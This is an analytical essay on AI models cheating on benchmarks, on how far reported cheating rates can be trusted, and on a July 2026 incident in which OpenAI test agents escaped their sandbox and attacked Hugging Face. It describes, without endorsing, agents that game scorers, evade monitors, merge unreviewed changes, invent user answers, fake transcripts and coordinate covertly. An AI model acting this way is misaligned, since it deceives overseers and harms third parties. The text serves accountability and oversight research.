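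The choice of method would have mattered commercially if anyone had advertised the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would have been far ahead of both. R&D World reported that OpenAI instead led its launch with a record score of 88.8 on a command-line test called Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5. There is no evidence that Sol cheated on that test, but very little cheating would be enough to produce a 0.8-point lead, so a reader would want to know whether anyone had checked the runs.

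OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How often models cheat

Sol's cheating rate was the highest recorded on METR's tasks, but GPT-5.4 had a higher rate in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute ran five models through cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its runs, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude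 Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and the others presumably had similar numbers, so the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance.

These are attempts, including failed ones. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and believes no model has cheated successfully in its published results. But in one serious attempt, after staff accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert.

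In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation described using an AI tool to search the center's past test logs for successful cheating. They found models looking up solutions online, switching off the checks in a test, and crashing a server when the task was to exploit a specific flaw in it. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of logs on two public benchmarks and 4.8% on an internal one.

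They count a run as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the measurement, even if the model didn't understand that it was breaking a rule. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, says cheating makes comparisons unfair because it in effect penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions.

In 2025, METR found that o3's rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the test. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the entire scoring function. Those tasks may also have been harder.

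Asking o3 not to cheat didn't solve the problem. In a table that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat on one task in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the increase means little. The people METR paid to do its tasks could earn more by scoring well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

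Cheating is also hard to detect. METR checked runs by an older Claude model in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by using a language model as a monitor. Neither method found all five known cases. Both found the same two, the monitor alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found the fifth. Rogero cites a much higher rate from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

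### Cursor's 63%

The most widely quoted figure comes from Cursor, a competitor of Anthropic that sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor examined 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software bugs that have already been fixed. An AI auditor read each run without knowing whether it had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's saved history.

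Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the problems whose answers it had looked up. So the model could apparently solve most of those problems without the shortcut, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from its training. It had cheated in 63% of its successes, but only about a sixth of all its successes depended on the leak.

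One can also question whether looking up a fix is cheating, since a programmer who found an existing solution would be foolish not to use it. Jain accepts that some tests should allow such searches, and objects only when a score presented as coding ability partly measures the ability to find answers.

Cursor has reason to discredit public benchmarks, since it promotes its own, built from private code. But its own product, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor listed 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Closing the leaks moved Composer from ninth place to last and moved Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum setting, from fifteenth to eighth. Opus 4.6 had ranked lower before the leaks were closed because it barely used the shortcuts, a problem NIST had warned about.

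Researchers at three Chinese institutions independently found a similar problem. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) summarizes their corrected version of the benchmark, on which one of the highest-ranked models scored 21.48 percentage points lower.

### Cheating in ordinary work

People who use coding agents care more about their own projects than about tests. In the real coding sessions that Transluce studied, severe overselling (misrepresenting how well the work went) and severe evasion of monitoring each occurred about 2% of the time. In one session, a project's settings required a person to approve changes before they went live. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own unreviewed work and then restored the requirement. In another, the agent used a tool to ask the user questions and got 16 blank replies. It made up an answer to each question and recorded the answers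 as the user's decisions.

The average hides a lot of variation. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. Users with no such rules could not appear in the count. The researchers also found lies of omission hard to detect. They warn against comparing models because people use different models for different work.

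OpenAI has published a much lower figure for Sol. Transformer reports that OpenAI used its own employees' coding tasks to estimate that in about one in 400 tasks, Sol does something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and inventing research results. At that rate, someone who gives Sol 20 tasks each working day would see this about once a month.

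| Measured by | What they examined | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on a broad set of software tasks | Reward hacking | 0.7% of runs |
| METR, cited by Rogero | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early MirrorCode | Attempts to reward hack | About 80% of attempts |
| Hamin and Edelman | Past logs from three benchmarks | Successes due to cheating | At least 0.1% to 4.8% of logs |
| AISI | Five models on cybersecurity tasks | Attempts to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
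| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Retrieving a known fix | 63% of successful runs |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| OpenAI, cited by Transformer | GPT-5.6 Sol on employees' coding tasks | Actions users would strongly object to | About 0.25% of tasks |

A company could truthfully quote almost any rate in this range by choosing the tasks, the definition and the denominator. OpenAI's 0.25% and the British institute's 12.6% are both correct for the same model, but a customer who saw only one would get a poor idea of the problem.

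### What developers volunteered

The developers themselves reported much of the bad news. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the GPT-5.6 models go beyond what users intended more than GPT-5.5 did, but stresses that absolute rates are low. This admission appears near the top, in a list of the six most important things to know, but in an item that begins with the models' cybersecurity skills. The card also mentions cheating on tasks and fabricated research results, and advises people to supervise Sol's work as a coding agent. This advice is commercially awkward because agents appeal to customers by needing less supervision.

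Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and then searched for the answer key. Rogero counts two successes and 16 failed attempts in Anthropic's analysis. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Staff were suspicious because the model had not improved on other tests, and they traced the jump to a reward hack.

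OpenAI stopped reporting results on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after it found that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory, according to Cursor. OpenAI also found faulty tests in nearly 60% of the problems that models had failed to solve.

These cases count against a simple version of the underreporting argument, because the companies could have kept quiet about most of them. The companies also differed in how much they gave up by disclosing them. Poolside disowned a score that it had not used to sell anything. OpenAI dropped a benchmark on which its competitors' scores were equally doubtful. Cursor gave up more by conceding that it could not rely on its own model's standard SWE-bench Pro score, although the concession also helped it promote its private benchmark. OpenAI gave up the most with its admissions about Sol, a flagship model it was just launching.

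### When a low rate is a bad sign

METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared so much of Sol's misbehavior. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could find cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also find something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR warned that it could become more worried if future models seem to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

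The concern comes from an obvious way companies might try to reduce cheating, which is to penalize the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating during training. This discourages only the cheating that the monitor catches. METR pointed out in 2025 that a model trained this way has a reason to cheat more subtly, and cited experiments at OpenAI in which models did so.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so the company reports a rate of 8%. The company then retrains the model, and the reported rate falls to 4%.

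| | True cheating rate | Share caught | Reported rate | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Model cheats less | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Model hides it better | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

Both retrained models would look equally improved in a system card, but the one that hides its cheating does three times as much undetected cheating as the original. If customers or regulators reward the lowest published rate, they will reward both companies equally, and the company that taught its model to hide may have spent less. That company may not have intended this, and its staff may believe the 4% figure.

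Sol had already shown some ambiguous signs. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which also tested Sol, found that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at noticing tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so, a possibility OpenAI raised in the system card.

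Developers can earn trust in a low cheating rate by showing how the rate fell. This helps answer the objection that METR's warning could seem unfair, since a high rate counts against developers and a low one arouses suspicion. When a monitor detects cheating, METR recommends fixing the flaw that made it possible, without penalizing the model. METR also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which leaves the model under less pressure to hide its intentions there. A low rate after changes like these is much better evidence than the same rate after heavy training against the monitor.

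It also helps to know how much cheating the monitor misses. AISI estimated this for its own monitor by testing it on cheating that staff had already identified by hand, but that check leaves out any cheating the staff failed to recognize. METR concluded that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. In July, within weeks of METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

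## The Hugging Face attack and the outside investigation of it

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, an automatically scored test, to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents trying to beat the scorer escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards reduced for the test, but most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

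OpenAI disclosed the attack in stages over five weeks and let three outside researchers examine part of the evidence. Readers can compare what the company volunteered, what the researchers added under conditions the company set, and what became public only when a state began asking questions.

### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, most of which happened between July 11 and July 13.

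OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and would fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores.

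### Five weeks of disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on its own systems, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already canceled.

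The next day, OpenAI (2026) published its first notice. OpenAI admitted that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the attack, and said their motive was to obtain the test's solutions. It credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack, but did not mention that OpenAI had taken a week to detect it, that the agents had sent messages to one another, or that there had been an earlier break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI described its findings as preliminary, so its mistake about the motive is forgivable. But it also used the notice to invite security teams to apply for access to its models, which helps explain why the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the notice "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

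Others in the industry pressed for more disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face then published its own 23-page account. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its notice alongside that account. These revealed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack.

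OpenAI gave a much fuller account on August 5, in a talk by two employees at the Black Hat security conference, and a video followed a day later. The employees described the agents' message board, traced the activity back to May, and revealed that agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems days before attacking Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that many people praised the company's candor.

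On August 26, the same day as the outside report, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a shorter summary. The technical report, which contained the least flattering facts so far, says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 another alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and they found that its agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled a more serious compromise on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had rebuilt the board by the next day.

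| Event | When OpenAI staff learned of it | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| An agent used a message board and reached the internet without permission | Late May | By August 26 |
| Responders traced an alert to the test and let the test continue | June 27 | By August 26 |
| Agents took administrator control of an internal service | July 5 | August 5 |
| OpenAI's agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 |

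OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack within a day of discovering it, but it had little choice. Hugging Face told OpenAI on July 20 that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The disclosures about May and June are better evidence of candor, because outsiders would have struggled to discover what OpenAI's staff had seen. Those disclosures took longer, but OpenAI had a large investigation to finish first. It had searched more than 7 billion log entries by the time of the Black Hat talk.

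The summary is somewhat gentler than the full report. It mentions the sighting in late May and says that early warnings should have led to a faster response, but its 16-entry timeline leaves out the June 27 alert. A reader of the summary would not learn that responders had connected the message board to the test and let the test continue.

On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's technical report left out the exact prompt its researchers had used, code snippets, and the unsettling messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. Forlini also described the report as less technical than Hugging Face's. Leaving out the messages matters less, since the talk had already made them public. The prompt would be more useful, because someone trying to work out why the agents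 cheated would want to know exactly what OpenAI had told them to do.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed on terms on July 29. The company chose the dates that they would cover, June 26 to July 13. They would answer seven questions, about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. METR had described a similar kind of inquiry in an earlier proposal, but three topics from that proposal were missing:

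- whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior

The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation. In practice, the researchers read almost nothing from before July 7. They could describe what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff had properly handled the warnings in May and June, so in AI oversight they would be called evaluators rather than auditors.

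The missing question about training matters most for understanding reward hacking. OpenAI reports that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training then reinforced it. This is probably true, since it reflects badly on OpenAI. OpenAI also reports that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That claim reassures customers, so it needs an outside check more than the first. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to assess either claim, though they thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

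The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data and talk to staff, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. They therefore could not repeat the test with different instructions or possible tasks, which would have been the most direct way to investigate why the model had behaved as it did.

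The researchers' access to evidence improved over time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, during which it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can show how the attack happened, but not how many agents stayed out of it. After the researchers raised questions, OpenAI invited them back for two more days, and later for another two. On the last visit it gave them a much broader set, chosen by searching for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

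The researchers tested how complete their collection of transcripts was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts may also have been inaccurate, because the agents had been trying to falsify them. About 7% contained faked entries. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but more skillful ones would have been harder to spot.

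Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol did not point out that this was plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

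OpenAI also had a say over publication. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property, and the researchers had to paraphrase others. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report says so. One of the omissions the report discloses concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, the same area as the excluded question about training.

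The researchers took no fee, but they used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. This conflict of interest is smaller than it sounds, since they used the access to investigate OpenAI's own incident. METR's need for future access to AI companies seems a more serious conflict.

### The fear of discouraging the next company

Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they were aware they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future serious incidents, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and say that OpenAI was very forthcoming, but readers cannot tell which judgments would otherwise have been different.

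Softening a report could still be reasonable, even from the public's point of view. Suppose blunt investigators would reveal everything important about an incident, but only four companies in ten would let them in. Gentler investigators would reveal 80% of what matters, and seven companies in ten would let them in. Over ten incidents, the blunt approach would produce four full accounts, and the gentle one would produce the equivalent of 5.6. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The missing 20% is also likely to be whatever the companies least want people to read, which this calculation doesn't take into account.

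This inquiry was arguably not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the evidence and the model that read it, and could cut what it considered confidential. It could also have declined to invite the researchers back. If a drug company had this much control over an inquiry into its own product, few people would accept the result as independent.

The best reply is that OpenAI had no apparent obligation to invite anyone, and the public learned a good deal because it did. The outside report corrected the motive OpenAI had given in July. OpenAI also expanded access when the researchers asked, and raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The researchers' drafts also gave them some leverage. OpenAI arranged the last visit after they noted in a draft that the data was incomplete, presumably because it preferred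 a fuller report to one that listed missing evidence. Giving investigators the right to publish the limits of their investigation can therefore improve it.

OpenAI's disclosure also helped another company find problems. After the attack became public, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models breaking into outside systems. It might not have looked so soon without OpenAI's admission. Investigators have reason to worry about scaring companies into silence, since that could prevent discoveries like these. But they have this worry mainly because companies can refuse to cooperate.

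### How aviation handles the same problem

Airlines and aircraft makers have just as much reason to fear an investigation, but in the United States they cannot refuse one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates civil air accidents and recommends improvements, but it cannot fine anyone or regulate the industry.

| | Outside inquiry at OpenAI | NTSB inquiry |
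|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | OpenAI | The board, under federal law |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The board |
| How investigators get evidence | By asking OpenAI | By inspection and, if necessary, subpoena |
| Who decides what to publish | OpenAI can remove non-public information | The board, within legal limits |
| Typical length | Four weeks in this case | One to two years |

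The board still needs help from manufacturers and airlines, whose engineers understand the aircraft best, so it lets them take part in investigations. The outside researchers at OpenAI similarly relied on the company's staff to explain its data. But the board controls the terms of the companies' participation. In 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased information about a panel that had blown off one of its 737 Max jets, the board cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing.

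Aviation law also protects some secrets. The board cannot release cockpit voice recordings, though it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. It can publish a trade secret when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company a chance to object. An AI investigation could work the same way. OpenAI may have had good reasons to limit how much raw reasoning was quoted, since competitors could study it, but someone outside OpenAI could have weighed those reasons against the public's interest in the text.

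Federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can often use the facts its staff collected. This lowers the legal risk to companies of cooperating. It also leaves the board to learn from an accident and the courts to decide who should pay for it. AI companies have no comparable protection.

The comparison's obvious weakness is that a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI agent can break out of a test without anyone outside the company noticing. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack, the public would have depended on OpenAI to report it. Aviation has a separate system for less visible problems. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and regulators generally waive penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation that did not cause an accident. A similar arrangement for AI companies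 would reward early reports of incidents like those of May and June, before anyone outside was harmed.

Speed is an advantage of the voluntary approach. Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after agreeing on terms, and AI companies may release several new models in the time an air accident investigation takes. But the board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, so a compulsory inquiry need not keep the public waiting for a year. It would need staff who can analyze thousands of transcripts quickly, though, and they would probably also be tempted to have a model do the reading.

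### California and Europe ask for the records

No such board exists for AI, so governments have used their existing powers. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance.

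According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In July, the company had agreed to an outside inquiry that could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Less than four months later, the public learned of dozens of other incidents from the state's lawsuit.

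IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 cases were reported by the company and are not all confirmed cyberattacks, and that many may have been minor. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. But the state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics site in June, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). A list of the incidents, with a sentence or two about each, would settle much of this disagreement.

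California says it has asked for such details and not received them. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. It argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It cites both its own technical report and the outside one as proof of its openness. No court has ruled on any of the claims yet.

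If the suit goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not being settled before trial, although the lawsuits against Meta brought out many internal documents before a trial began. A court could examine questions that OpenAI's agreement with the researchers left out, such as who saw the June 27 warning and why the test continued. But the process would be slow, and lawyers on each side would choose the documents that helped their case.

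The financial penalties might be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the free credits the outside researchers used. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how the company tests and monitors its models could cost it far more than the penalties.

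The suit may also make other companies more cautious about what they publish. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But if OpenAI had disclosed less, its silence could have strengthened the claim that it misled the public, as in Meta's New Mexico case.

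Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their agents' break-ins and asked whether these had affected organizations in the European Union. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, under a law that allows it to fine them. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies.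 Anthropic faces the same inquiry as OpenAI even though it found its three cases by searching its own records and then disclosed them.

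## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While governments were demanding OpenAI's records, OpenAI and Anthropic were promising to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator can see training data and unreleased models without a subpoena, and may notice a problem before it hurts anyone. But how much the evaluators see depends on agreements that each company negotiates with organizations it has chosen.

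### From pledges to agreements

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress in AI capabilities and committing Anthropic to embedding evaluators. Altman responded that day by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

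Anthropic described the idea more fully in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. They could then verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, which would make them auditors as well as evaluators.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord signaled no government regulation for now but set out voluntary steps, including work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A company could probably take that step while giving much less access than Altman had promised, for instance by giving an evaluator a few weeks with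 selected models.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

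Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, and the practice of companies paying their own auditors has a troubled history in financial and pollution auditing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

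Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fee. The companies have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers, so a report that Claude fakes its coding results could reduce sales for both. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation deal didn't mention this potential conflict. Tom's Guide also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators object to embedding organizations that do much other business with the company they examine, which would probably include Accenture.

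Anthropic can still argue for choosing Accenture on the grounds that the firm knows how businesses use AI. There are also few alternatives. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organizations exist worldwide. But Accenture's expertise doesn't remove its incentive to keep customers buying Claude, so Anthropic would also need an evaluator with no sales at stake.

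Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

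Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. METR had worked under much tighter terms a few months earlier, when it and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in a summer pilot. They found flaws but could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

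Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Only METR has reached the top tier, although Anthropic introduced Accenture in September as an embedded evaluator and wrote that such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

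Anthropic's post says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment from AI companies but has disclosed other ties to them. It works in a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organizations. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, and its disclosures at least let readers take these ties into account.

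### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they run. The table compares three of these agreements with Anthropic's two.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
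|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Length | Began by October 2026 | Investment planned over five years | First phase covers one training run | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 |
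| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Alignment, safeguards and attempts to break them | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether training encourages it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access to training | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Less than METR's so far | Saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Selected models, training data and records of changes to training | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
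| Access to staff | May talk as colleagues do, with some topics excluded | Less than METR's so far | As OpenAI agrees | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI makes available |
| Redaction and delay | Narrow categories set in advance; no veto | Unsettled | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay | The same, but OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public material and a delay |
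| What the evaluator may publish | Its own assessments | Less than METR may | Its own findings | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Findings on released models only |

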